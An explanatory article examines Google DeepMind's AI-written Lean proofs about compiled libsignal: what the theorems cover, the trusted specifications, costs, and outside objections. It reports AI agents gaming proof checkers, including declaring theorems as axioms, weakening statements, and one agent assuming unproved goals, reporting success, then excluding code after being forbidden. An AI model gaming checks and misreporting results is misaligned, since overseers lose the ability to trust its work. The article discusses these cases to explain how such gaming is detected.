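An `axiom` in Lean is a statement that the author assumes without proof. If an agent states the theorem as an axiom under another name, the kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom, even though the agent has only assumed it. An agent could also change the definition of `decrypt`, or prove a weaker statement and give it the original name. An agent under pressure to produce something that Lean accepts may do either without intending to cheat.

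People can't look for such tricks in millions of lines, so a program has to. It can compare the statement and definitions with the approved ones and have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Without such a program, proofs can go unchecked, as happened in libcrux.

Gatekeeping cannot catch errors in the approved specification. To find those, the project relied on the experts' review and on an audit of the proof, in which the agents flagged places for people to recheck.

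### 46 lines for every instruction

The program under test was a small command-line tool linked with libsignal. VPNLab reports that the team compiled libsignal and the SPQR library for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler. Antipov puts the code covered at about 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 instructions. The two figures are equivalent because every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long.

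With 6.5 million lines of proof, that makes

6,500,000 / 140,000 ≈ 46

lines of proof for each machine instruction. This is only an average. Many of the lines must deal with the protocol and the attacker, and these don't belong to any particular instruction.

The proofs' length is also a poor measure of how much mathematics they contain, because AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes another project that used AI agents to write Lean proofs. The agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, or roughly 25 lines per theorem, and the researchers found the proofs wordier than those people write. They kept the length manageable through automation and prescriptive prompts, and only 14 of the proofs were longer than 500 lines. The Signal development is about 50 times as large in total.

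The report and the blog post give three different line counts. Chaudhuri and colleagues give about 6.5 million lines in the report. The blog post has "over six million" in its text but "over three million" in its page description, the summary that search engines and link previews display. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, but "over three million" would be an odd way to describe 6.5 million.

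The description most likely contains an earlier count that nobody updated. The blog post probably had the higher number from the start. Google DeepMind edited the page at 13:17 UTC, but Schock's article, time-stamped 12:04 UTC, four minutes after the post appeared, already gives the figure as more than six million.

Readers don't have to go through all of this to know what the proofs establish. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction descriptions, which people have to accept or examine. The kernel has checked about 250 lines of proof for each of those lines.

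### The one percent

Kohli and Chaudhuri write that the places the agents flagged for human review came to "just one percent of the codebase". Reporters have interpreted this differently. VPNLab takes it to mean one percent of the 6.5 million lines of proof. EconoTimes repeats the word "codebase" without saying which codebase it means. Newzroom dot Africa does the same at first, but later writes that the agents ask people to resolve about one percent of "issues", which would be a different measure.

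VPNLab's reading fits the blog post best. The sentence is about agents auditing the proof, and the next one explains that Lean automatically checks the rest. Lean checks Lean files, and can check Signal's machine code only through them. On VPNLab's reading, one percent would be about 65,000 lines. If "codebase" meant Signal's compiled code, it would be about 1,400 instructions.

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but it can't judge whether the definitions are the right ones, as with the toy `encrypt` function, so people still had to look at some of the proof. The flagged lines were probably mostly definitions and theorem statements, where Lean wouldn't catch a mistake.

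The one percent of lines that the agents flagged may be the 26,000 lines that readers have to take on trust. Those are only 0.4 percent of 6.5 million lines, but almost 0.9 percent of the three million lines in the page description. Perhaps someone calculated the one percent when the proof was half its final length and left it in the text after the total changed. This is a guess, and the agents may well have flagged a different set of lines.

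The kernel checked all the proofs and the experts reviewed every specification, so on any of these readings, the figure does not mean that 99 percent of the work went unchecked.

### Time, money and computing power

Five people working for four weeks is twenty person-weeks. According to Schock, Google DeepMind says tasks like this used to take expert teams years. Newzroom dot Africa says verifying Signal's core code took four weeks, so the twenty person-weeks probably exclude most of the work of building AlphaProof Code. The project could also draw on years of research into what Signal's security properties should be, and VPNLab says it built partly on earlier verification done without AI.

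Antipov points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the cost of producing the proofs. VPNLab reports only that Google told WIRED the approach is computationally demanding. The length of the proofs is a poor guide to the cost because it leaves out failed attempts and the computing power used to draft specifications and audit the result.

Other researchers have published such figures. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* estimates a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, varying widely between algorithms and between AI models. The researchers used commercially available agents, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed most of the proofs. They also measured time and cost separately for seven hard proofs that they thought would each take a person hours to write. These figures can't be applied to Signal, because the researchers verified cryptographic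 algorithms in Rust, while Google DeepMind proved properties of a whole protocol in machine code. But another team could use them to estimate roughly what a similar project would cost.

Without such a figure, Chaudhuri and colleagues' broadest conclusion is hard to assess. They write that formal verification has historically been too expensive for most software, and that their results suggest AI can make it practical for real-world systems. Twenty person-weeks is good evidence that verification now needs much less expert labour than it did. But it may still be expensive if the computing bill is large, and a nonprofit like Signal would have to pay that bill each time it updated the proofs.

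Chaudhuri told WIRED that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. Newzroom dot Africa reports that Google DeepMind still has work to do on tools, computing power and how verification fits into software development. It also reports that the company wants to combine the method with CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing security flaws.

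## What the published theorems prove, and what they leave out

Google DeepMind's theorems are about one executable file. The team built it by compiling libsignal 0.105.4 for 64-bit ARM Linux as part of a small command-line program, which Antipov calls libsignal-cli. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that their proofs concern libsignal's "unmodified code". EconoTimes calls the same file a "harness", meaning a program built for a test, and points out that the team did not verify all of libsignal.

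Both descriptions are accurate. Libsignal is a library, a collection of functions that other programs use, and it can't run on its own. Signal's Android app calls these functions when Alice sends a message, and the test program calls them to set up a session and exchange messages. The researchers left the library as Signal wrote it and only changed the program that calls it.

The surrounding program affects which parts of libsignal the theorems cover. A compiler normally leaves out library functions that a program never uses, and a program for one-to-one chats has little use for libsignal's group chat code. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster, sometimes by copying a library function into the function that calls it. The instructions on Alice's phone can therefore differ from those in the test program even if the Rust code is identical. VPNLab reports that the team did not verify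 the phone apps directly, and expects the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

### What the attacker may do

According to the anoni.net community, the attacker controls the network and Signal's servers, and can also steal long-term keys or the whole state of either Alice or Bob. Controlling the servers lets the attacker, for example, pretend that Bob has run out of single-use prekeys, so that Alice's phone leaves DH4 out when it computes SK.

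However, the attacker cannot give Alice a false identity key for Bob, because the theorems assume that each of them has the other's real key from the start. In practice, Alice's phone gets Bob's identity key from the server that the attacker controls. The theorems therefore cover Alice and Bob if they have checked that their safety numbers match, or if the server was honest when they first made contact. Antipov adds that AlphaProof Code did not assess Automatic Key Verification, which Signal introduced in August.

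An attacker who copies Alice's entire state can read some later messages and any delayed ones. A theorem that all her messages stay secret after that would be false, so the specification has to state which ones stay secret.

For forward secrecy, those are earlier messages whose keys the phone has already deleted.

According to the anoni.net article, post-compromise security requires that the attacker not actively interfere at the next key update. In the earlier example, the attacker must let Bob's message 12 through unaltered. This guarantee is close to the usual definition and stronger than the one the first ProVerif analysis of Signal gave.

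The guarantee must also cover only a single session. Said and Morio described an attack in which a thief opens new sessions in Alice's name. This attack works against the real protocol, so a correct theorem about recovery has to exclude it from its scope.

### Which properties hold against which attackers

VPNLab counts ten theorems. Chaudhuri and colleagues divide the security proofs into symbolic and computational ones, and treat guarantees about the binary (the compiled file) separately. How strong the evidence is for each property depends on whether the attacker will ever have a quantum computer:

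| Property | Attacker with ordinary computers | Attacker who later gets a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the PQXDH handshake | Symbolic proof | Symbolic proof |
| Secrecy and authenticity of messages | Computational proof | No computational proof |
| Forward secrecy | Computational proof | No computational proof |
| Post-compromise security | Computational proof, if the attacker does not interfere at the next key update | No proof of the recovery that SPQR should add |

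The computational proofs cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together, according to EconoTimes. This is useful because most earlier work covered one or the other, and Cheval and colleagues' combined proof was partial.

### From bytes to keys

Security theorems are about keys, messages and sessions, but machine code works only on numbers in registers and memory. A security proof about machine code therefore needs something to connect those numbers to what they represent.

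The usual solution is to write a mathematical function that does the same job as the program, and prove that the two always agree. Suppose `Model` takes Alice's session state *s* and an incoming message *m*, and returns her new state together with the decrypted text. Then the theorem has roughly this form, for every *s* and *m*:

Run(code, bytes of *s*, bytes of *m*) = bytes of Model(*s*, *m*)

This is the general pattern, and a real Lean theorem has many more details, such as where each value sits in memory. The left side is the result of applying the rules for AArch64 instructions one after another, and the right side is the result the code should produce.

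If the program lacks the line from earlier that deletes a used message key, nobody can complete the proof from the machine code to the security property. If `Model` deletes the key and the program doesn't, the two differ and the equation is false. If `Model` omits the deletion too, the equation holds, but `Model` lacks forward secrecy and the proof fails at that point.

Working on the compiled file means nobody has to trust the Rust compiler. If the compiler introduced a bug that changed a result, the equation would be false. The earlier proofs about SPQR apply only to its Rust source code, as will those Signal Shot is planning.

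But the equation compares only results. Two programs can return the same bytes but take different amounts of time, and an attacker who measures the time may learn something about the key. The researchers left out such side channels, which also include a device's power use.

The theorems also leave out "other secrets in memory", in anoni.net's words. This seems most likely to mean that the specification defines Alice's state as her session record, so a copy of an old key elsewhere in memory isn't part of what the thief is assumed to get. For forward secrecy, the proofs would then show that the program removes used keys from the session record, but not that it wipes every copy. That would leave open the possibility that a compiler may remove an instruction that wipes a key, a problem that only examining the machine code can reveal.

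### The handshake and a future quantum computer

In a symbolic proof, the attacker's knowledge is a set K, which grows according to fixed rules. One rule covers decryption:

if enc(*k*, *m*) ∈ K and *k* ∈ K, then *m* ∈ K

Anyone who has a ciphertext and its key also has the message. The handshake is secret if no sequence of permitted actions puts SK into K.

A common way to give such an attacker a quantum computer is to add a rule for Diffie-Hellman keys. If g^*x* stands for the public key that belongs to the private key *x*, the rule is:

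if g^*x* ∈ K, then *x* ∈ K

The attacker can now work out every private Diffie-Hellman key from its public half, and so compute DH1 to DH4. But SK also depends on SS, the post-quantum secret. Alice's phone sent SS only in sealed form, and no rule lets the attacker recover it without Bob's post-quantum private key, so SK stays out of K.

EconoTimes describes the result as secrecy against a "future" quantum attacker. The theorem covers someone who records Alice's traffic now and gets a quantum computer later, but not someone who already has one and interferes with the handshake. Alice's phone accepts Bob's post-quantum key because his identity key signed it, and a quantum computer could forge that signature. The attacker could then substitute their own post-quantum key and learn SS. Kret and Schmidt's specification of PQXDH has the same limit.

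The other weakness is in the symbolic model itself, which treats a key as a single object that the attacker either has or lacks. The model can't represent an attacker who knows half the bits of a key or can guess it slightly more often than chance. Anoni.net likewise notes that the model can't show how well the actual bytes are protected. The symbolic theorem is good evidence that the handshake combines its ingredients correctly, but it assumes that ML-KEM, the post-quantum ingredient, is unbreakable.

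### Bounds on the chance of a break

The computational proofs replace these rules with games like the one Cohn-Gordon and colleagues used in 2016. In a game for authenticity, the attacker wins by making Bob's phone accept a message that Alice never sent.

Such a proof limits the attacker's advantage in terms of the chance of breaking the building blocks. In simplified form, bounds of this type look like this:

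Adv(protocol) ≤ *n* · (Adv(DH) + Adv(KDF) + Adv(cipher) + Adv(signature))

The factor *n* grows with the number of sessions and messages, often because the proof involves guessing in advance which session or message the attacker will target. As an illustration, suppose the sum in brackets is at most 2^−100 and *n* is 2^40, about a trillion. The attacker's advantage is then at most 2^−60, roughly one in a quintillion. The factors in a real bound depend on the proof.

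The published computational theorems consider only conventional attackers. A large quantum computer would break Diffie-Hellman, and the first term would become so large that the bound no longer ruled anything out. A computational proof that covered quantum attacks would have to rely on ML-KEM instead, and its definitions would have to allow for attackers who can run quantum algorithms.

EconoTimes mentions "stated assumptions" about the building blocks but doesn't list them. Readers of the Lean files may want to look for one about the identity key, which Signal uses for both signatures and Diffie-Hellman. Earlier computational proofs assumed a separate key for each use. A proof about unmodified code can't assume that, so the theorems presumably need to assume that the two uses remain secure together, which is stronger than assuming that each is secure alone.

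### What the proofs show about SPQR

For SPQR, the theorems establish only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet was without it. Up to a negligible difference, that amounts to:

Adv(Triple Ratchet) ≤ Adv(Double Ratchet)

Adding a second layer of cryptography can make a protocol less secure, as Bhargavan and colleagues' analysis of the first PQXDH specification showed. New code can also do harm in ways that aren't visible in the protocol's design, for example by overwriting the memory where the older code keeps its keys. Cheval and colleagues had already proved symbolically that the Double Ratchet keeps its main properties even if SPQR is completely insecure. Google DeepMind's proofs extend that assurance to compiled code.

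Signal added SPQR to make the protocol stronger. If an attacker steals Alice's keys, records the traffic that follows and later gets a quantum computer, only fresh secrets from SPQR can restore secrecy. The theorems don't prove that SPQR restores it, because they would hold even if SPQR contributed nothing.

Signal's own proofs of recovery are about its ProVerif models, so neither set of proofs connects post-quantum recovery to the code that runs.

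### 26,000 lines to take on trust

Anoni.net breaks down the lines that readers have to accept or examine for themselves as follows:

| Part of the trusted base | Lines | Share of 6.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | about 18,000 | 0.28% |
| Description of how machine code behaves | about 8,000 | 0.12% |
| Total | about 26,000 | 0.40% |

A careful reader covering 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted base and more than thirty years to read the proofs.

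An error in either part could leave a theorem true but worthless. For example, the `add` instruction wraps around when a sum no longer fits into 64 bits. If x1 holds 2^64 − 1 and x2 holds 1, a real processor puts 0 into x0. If the description of the processor left out the wraparound, the result would be 2^64 instead. Lean would then accept a proof that a certain counter never returns to zero, even though it does on a phone. Returning to zero could be a serious flaw in a cipher that needs a new value for every message.

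Researchers can look for such errors by running instructions on a real ARM chip and comparing the results with the description. The other 18,000 lines have no similar test, because no machine can check whether a definition of forward secrecy is the right one. People have to read the definition and think about what an attacker might do.

The line count leaves out some things the theorems depend on. The chip has to work as its manual describes, and Linux has to carry out the program's requests, such as supplying memory or random numbers. The count doesn't include Lean's kernel either.

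### Ciphers and keys

The proofs skip the cryptographic primitives, even though these are part of the executable. Instead, specifications describe how each one should behave, and the theorems take this as given. A small example in Lean shows how that works:

```lean
theorem two_layers (enc dec : Nat → Nat → Nat)
    (correct : ∀ key text, dec key (enc key text) = text)
    (key message : Nat) :
    dec key (dec key (enc key (enc key message))) = message := by
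  rw [correct, correct]
```

The theorem applies to any two functions `enc` and `dec`. The second line states the assumption that decryption undoes encryption, and the conclusion is that decrypting twice recovers a message that was encrypted twice. The last line proves this by applying the assumption twice. The assumption is visible in the theorem's statement, unlike the hidden axiom that an agent might use as a shortcut. But if a programmer made a mistake in the real `dec`, the theorem would remain true and would no longer apply to the program.

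The proofs assume that the cipher is secure in principle and that the code computes it correctly. Every computational proof about a protocol has to make the first assumption in some form, but the second is avoidable. The byte-order bug in libcrux, for example, was in the code of a primitive, and proofs that assume ML-KEM works would not reveal another bug like it. Work on individual functions, such as Signal Shot's proofs about elliptic-curve arithmetic in Rust, could help remove the second assumption, although those proofs concern source code and would still need to be connected to the binary.

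The team also left out the code that generates keys. If a faulty generator could produce only a million different private keys, an attacker could try them all, and neither ratchet would give much protection. The theorems assume that this does not happen.

### Groups, devices and servers

The theorems cover chats between two people but not group chats. VPNLab reports that the researchers left group messaging for future work. The theorems also don't cover sealed sender, the mechanism that hides a message's sender from Signal's servers.

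The machine-code theorems also apply only if each person uses a single device. Many people link a laptop to their phone, and each extra device gives attackers another place to steal messages from. Antipov points out that attackers who get their own device linked to someone's chats don't need to break any encryption, and that such an attack has already been documented.

The theorems leave out the server software, but they assume that the attacker already controls the servers, so no server bug could reveal the message contents they protect. The proofs don't cover whether a server delivers messages at all, or what records the servers keep about users. anoni.net reports that when a US grand jury subpoenaed information about four phone numbers in October 2026, three had no account, and for the fourth Signal handed over the time when the user created the account and the date of its last connection.

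The published theorems do not cover most of what happens on the phone outside the protocol code. An app could decrypt a message correctly and then store it insecurely, or malware could read it off the screen.

### Two old bugs, put back

Lean can't check whether a specification matches its intended meaning, so the team tested the specification on code they knew to be faulty. They reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, one at a time, into an isolated copy of libsignal. According to WIRED, as quoted by Schneier, AlphaProof Code identified both and showed that the old versions "could not be formally verified".

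VPNLab and EconoTimes describe a stronger result, in which the agents produced machine-checked proofs that the faulty versions were insecure. The difference matters, because an agent can fail to find a proof for many reasons, such as running out of time. A proof of insecurity leaves no such doubt. Most security theorems have the form "if the assumptions A hold, then the property B holds". To disprove one, somebody has to prove:

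A ∧ not B

There is a situation in which all the assumptions hold and the attacker still wins. If the assumptions contradicted one another, no situation could satisfy them, and the theorem would be true of any program, however bad. By finding a situation that satisfies them, the agents also showed that the theorems they tested are not empty in this way.

Antipov describes the bugs in general terms. One made libsignal save an unsafe session state, and the other interfered with the check on a public key when someone reconnected. They sound like the two libsignal flaws that Cheval and colleagues reported in April 2026, the saved unfinished session and the replay with an altered public key. If they are the same, the specifications are precise enough to catch mistakes in libsignal's session management.

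Still, two bugs are a small sample. Specifications that miss a third of such bugs would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones about 44 percent of the time. These two weren't chosen at random, either. The researchers knew about them and could have written the specifications with them in mind. According to EconoTimes, each bug violated a symbolic theorem, so the exercise didn't test the computational definitions.

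The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. This is expected given that they completed the proofs, because a flaw that broke a proved property would have made that property impossible to prove. The excluded parts could still contain flaws.

### Fifteen gaps in an older analysis

Antipov reports that the researchers also found 15 gaps and errors in the mathematics of an earlier scientific analysis of the Double Ratchet. He does not name the analysis, and he adds that the gaps and errors were not in Signal's current code.

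A theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap. Someone writing a proof on paper might call one case "similar" to another when it needs a different argument. Lean rejects such gaps, which readers tend to let pass. Often someone can supply the missing argument. In other cases the theorem needs an extra assumption or is false. The number 15 alone doesn't show how many of the problems were of each kind, and none is an attack on Signal unless someone can turn it into one.

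The finding supports Cheval and colleagues' complaint that handwritten proofs about Signal are very hard to check. It is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind's own specifications are right, because Lean can expose a missing step in an argument but would have accepted a mistaken definition in the older analysis.

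## How Signal and outside researchers responded

Some of Signal's staff knew about the project before it became public. Schock reports that Signal employees gave feedback on the method and that Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, praised the approach. Kret wrote the PQXDH specification with Rolfe Schmidt, so he is well placed to judge part of the approach. The article carries a notice that Schock produced it with AI assistance, so both points would benefit from a second source.

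Someone at Signal could praise the approach without endorsing the forward secrecy theorem. To endorse it, they would have to read the definitions behind it and agree that these describe the thefts Signal wants to protect people from. The feedback may have included such an endorsement, or it may have been general advice.

The reported praise does not commit Signal to changing how it works. Its engineers already maintain proofs about the core of SPQR. In 2025 Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen hoped to extend the proofs to more of Signal's code and verify "more ambitious correctness and security properties". Google DeepMind has now proved properties of that kind.

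Apart from comments quoted in WIRED's article, two news searches in early December 2026 found one named outside reaction. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer who did not co-write the technical report, wrote "This seems like a good thing" on his blog on 17 November, above extracts from other people's accounts of the work. He did not assess the theorems. The searches did not cover Signal's site, specialist forums or researchers' personal accounts, so other experts may well have commented there.

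Signal Shot's partners would be obvious people to ask, but they are not entirely independent, because de Moura helps steer CSLib alongside Kohli and Chaudhuri.

Readers commenting on Schneier's post raised several objections, and researchers have made some of them more carefully when writing about AI-written proofs in general.

### Six million lines

Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, estimates that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. At that rate, the Signal proofs would fill 650 paperbacks. Robinson asks who will read them all and who could understand them.

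In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument against formal program verification, on the grounds that proof is a social process. People come to believe a theorem after others have read it, criticised it, generalised it and used it, and a proof that nobody reads never goes through this process. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, in response to OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. They call the release industrial pollution because the manuscripts compete for the limited attention of the people who could make sense of them.

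Their new target is mathematics, but the 1979 paper was about programs, so the argument applies to Signal too.

The best reply is that people want different things from the two kinds of proof. Mathematicians often read a proof for its ideas, which may help with other problems. Hardly anyone reads a proof that some function doesn't change the bytes of Alice's chain key for its ideas. They want to know whether the claim is true, and Lean's kernel can check that. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that once a proof is in Lean, the only thing left to judge is whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. Miranda was criticising benchmarks for which experts spend over a thousand hours grading proofs in ordinary language, but the argument also applies here. People would then need to read only the 26,000 lines of the trusted base, which would fill fewer than three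 of Robinson's paperbacks.

This answers the complaint about length, but not all of DeMillo and Lipton's argument. Those 26,000 lines still need the kind of criticism DeMillo and Lipton describe, and a few experts inside one company are a small community to provide it. PQXDH improved because outside researchers tried to prove properties of it and found that the specification wasn't precise enough.

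A comparison with proofs by Amazon Web Services suggests that better automation could also make the Signal proofs much shorter. Amazon's slides (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describe proofs about AArch64 code for ML-KEM's number theoretic transform, a step that speeds up multiplication. The code has about 500 lines and the proof 300 to 400, so there is less than one line of proof per line of code, compared with about 46 per instruction in the Signal proofs. The comparison is rough, because Amazon was proving that a single routine computes the right result, and had ready-made commands that carry out many proof steps at once.

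### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The more serious objection is that the specification may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discussed it in *The proof is in the spec*, six weeks before the release. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's programs in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Some people concluded that verification now took only a prompt, and others dismissed the exercise. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but note that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification work. The company writes in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that it plans to take part in Signal Shot.

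Google DeepMind worked on the compiled instructions, which greatly reduced the risk that the model differs from the program. The specification could still be wrong.

Expert review helps, but one round may not be enough. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built checkers for the output of automated solvers. The project needed a precise definition of AIR, an intermediate language between Verus, a verifier for Rust, and those solvers. The definition failed four of six independent reviews, each time after the project's own validator had reported full success.

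One of those reviews produced a working exploit. A reviewer found a symbol that two programs read differently. The first program approved one question and the second certified the answer to a different one, so a false result passed both. After the fix, a test compared the two programs on a million random inputs and a million altered files and found no disagreement.

Kohli and Chaudhuri write that human experts reviewed every specification for Signal. This description leaves out how many rounds of review there were and whether the reviewers tried to break the definitions or only read them.

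### What Philipp's agents got wrong

The best evidence about how this can go wrong in security software comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet. Philipp had AI agents write a large collection of programs and prove things about them. The collection includes ciphers, post-quantum schemes, a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH, and a client for the messaging network Matrix. He used GPT-5.5 first, then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money.

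The agents worked in SPARK, a part of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Its checker, GNATprove, breaks a program into small statements to prove, such as that an index never runs past the end of a list. When a proof failed, the agent saw the error and tried again. The supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. In total, GNATprove accepted 49,280 statements about roughly 77,700 lines of code. Philipp also ran 1,600 tests, some of which compared results with published answers or connected the programs to independent ones.

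Those tests found real defects that had survived the proofs. The clearest was in SSH, which derives its encryption keys like this:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

K is the secret both sides share, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. The agent swapped two of them:

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

GNATprove accepted everything because nobody had specified the order as something to prove. The handshake also worked, since it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program talked to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation.

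Philipp had only proved that the SSH code was free of run-time errors such as overflows. Google DeepMind proved much more about libsignal, but a security theorem could still hold despite a swap like this. Hashing the same inputs in a different order still gives a key that nobody can guess. If Alice and Bob both run libsignal, their phones make the same mistake and get the same key, so their messages arrive and stay secret. The fault would appear only when one of them connected to a separate program that followed Signal's published specification. A security theorem therefore doesn't prove that libsignal follows that specification in every detail.

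Another defect was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that comes in several sizes. The code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. It passed GNATprove's checks and the published tests for that size, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Google DeepMind's theorems assume that libsignal's ciphers work, so they would not reveal a similar fault in those ciphers.

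Philipp's agent also cheated. When it could not prove some statements about ML-KEM, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this, but the agent later began excluding code from the proof instead. He could not ban all exclusions, because code that communicates over the network needs them, so he relied on written instructions and human review, which are a weaker defence than Google DeepMind's automatic gatekeeping.

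Philipp's proofs are about source code, so they depend on the compiler, unlike Google DeepMind's. Neither project proved that its code runs in constant time, although Philipp used two tools to look for timing leaks.

The objection about specifications is right. Google DeepMind's test with two old bugs is one way to address it, and *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes others. The researchers test their formal specifications, prove extra properties of them, and rewrite theorems to make them easier for people to review, even when this makes the proofs harder. They start from published standards for algorithms, which reviewers can compare with the Lean version. Signal also publishes specifications, but they describe what devices should do, and no standard specifies exactly what a definition of forward secrecy should let an attacker steal.

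Philipp suggests having several agents work separately, all from the same standard, so they are less likely to share a wrong assumption. Signal Shot plans to write its own Lean definitions of Signal's protocols. If people outside Google DeepMind wrote them without copying the existing definitions, any disagreement between the two sets would be a good place to look for mistakes.

### "Proved secure"

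Headlines mostly avoided saying that Signal is "proved secure", a common worry about announcements like this. The site VPNLab made one of the strongest claims, that AI had proved that Signal's code "keeps its key security promises", but "key" is an important qualification, and a summary near the top of the article lists what the team did not verify. EconoTimes put "Compiled Signal Harness" in its headline, which is accurate but will mean little to most readers. In France, *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* (Claessens, 2026) asked what would happen if AI could prove software secure, and its summary mentions only "several" cryptographic guarantees.

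Ferreira (2026), *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, calls a mathematical proof "one heck of a security blanket" in its subheading. A proof can only establish a particular statement about a protocol, and the headline omits that statement. Kohli and Chaudhuri's title similarly refers to the formal verification of Signal's protocol. Researchers had already verified the protocol several times, and the new part was the link to compiled code.

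The day after the release, the blogger Ganglani (2026) warned in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that the team had not proved the absence of all bugs. Many bugs have nothing to do with secrecy. For example, an app could show messages in the wrong order and every theorem would still be true.

Other bugs could expose messages, including bugs in key generation, which the theorems leave out. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a real example, a 2008 security notice from Debian, which makes a version of Linux. Debian had to replace its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because the library's random number generator was predictable.

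VPNLab points out that WhatsApp's software was not part of the proof. The theorems about libsignal would still hold even if WhatsApp's own code had a fault. One reader of Schneier's blog extended the result too far, crediting the project with validating the guarantees behind WhatsApp and Google Messages.

### If the phone is compromised

Another of Schneier's readers wrote that without security at the end points, meaning the phones, "you've got worse than nothing". Robinson agreed. He argued that people talk about the strong links in a system and forget the others, and that an app with strong encryption can give them false confidence. He also claimed, without citing a source, that Apple, Google and Microsoft have built scanning into their operating systems that could be used to read messages on the device. He prefers to encrypt on a separate device, or with pencil and paper, although he expects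 few people would put up with the inconvenience.

The objection is correct about the limits of the theorems, since no proof about libsignal could stop malware on Alice's phone.

"Worse than nothing" goes too far. Without encryption, whoever controls a server or a network can read everybody's messages at once. Encryption forces attackers to break into particular phones instead, which takes more work and carries more risk of discovery. Proofs about libsignal make it less likely that someone can read messages from a server or a network, but they don't make phones harder to break into. If phones are now the easier target, that is a reason to verify the software around libsignal next.

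### Cost and scale

A reader called Rontea thought the hard part would be extending the method to complete applications without prohibitive cost. Google DeepMind has not given a cost figure, so people have to judge from other projects.

Philipp gives one of the few complete figures. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in charges for the AI models. For FrodoKEM alone, supervision took about six hours, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable job. That makes

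240 hours / 6 hours = 40

times less human work, or about 20 times once Philipp counts review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agents. He calls the comparison illustrative, since it rests on one developer and one program. These modules also had only the weaker proofs, about run-time errors.

In its June slides, the Lean FRO reports a smaller saving on a harder task. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The work took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five or six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls took two days.

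Neither project is similar enough to the Signal proofs to predict their cost. But both support Google DeepMind's claim that AI reduces expert labour, though how much depends heavily on what people want to prove.

The cost of keeping proofs up to date may matter more to Signal. Google DeepMind verified libsignal 0.105.4, while *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, from August 2026, cites version 0.96.3, and Said and Morio, writing in September, cite 0.88.1, so research on libsignal evidently goes out of date quickly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that agents lower both initial and maintenance costs. That is encouraging, but its proofs are based on the Rust source, not the machine code. WhatsApp could not simply adopt the libsignal proofs and share the expense, because its software is different.

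Another reader expected verification to be easy for many programs because they are simple finite-state machines, which can be in only a limited number of states. That may be true of a ticket machine, but it is much less true of libsignal, where a conversation can have any number of messages and two devices can have several sessions.

### Was it the first?

According to VPNLab, Google DeepMind claims to be the first to formally verify an implementation of a widely deployed protocol. The claim in the technical report is narrower and covers only proofs that connect security guarantees to unmodified code in wide use.

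Many verified cryptographic programs were already in use. Philipp lists several, and Microsoft describes another:

| Earlier work | Where people use it | What the proofs are about |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* and EverCrypt | Firefox, the Linux kernel, WireGuard | Cryptographic primitives |
| Amazon's s2n | Amazon's services | Parts of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic |
| Apple's corecrypto | Apple's devices | The post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
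| Microsoft's SymCrypt | Windows and Azure | New algorithms written in Rust |
| Signal and Cryspen's SPQR proofs | Signal | Correct results and no crashes in core code |

Most of these concern primitives, not protocols. But s2n and SPQR are serious counterexamples to the broad claim. s2n implements TLS, which is among the most widely deployed cryptographic protocols, and Amazon's researchers published their proofs about s2n in 2018.

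Like those earlier proofs, Google DeepMind's cover only parts of an implementation. They leave out libsignal's group chats, primitives and key generation. The broad claim fails whether or not partial verification counts, because others verified parts of an implementation first and Google DeepMind has not yet verified a complete one.

Nothing in the table contradicts the narrower claim. The s2n proofs compare code with a specification of what it should do, but do not establish that an attacker learns nothing from a TLS connection. The proofs about SPQR's code do not cover recovery, and Signal*, from 2019, was a new implementation.

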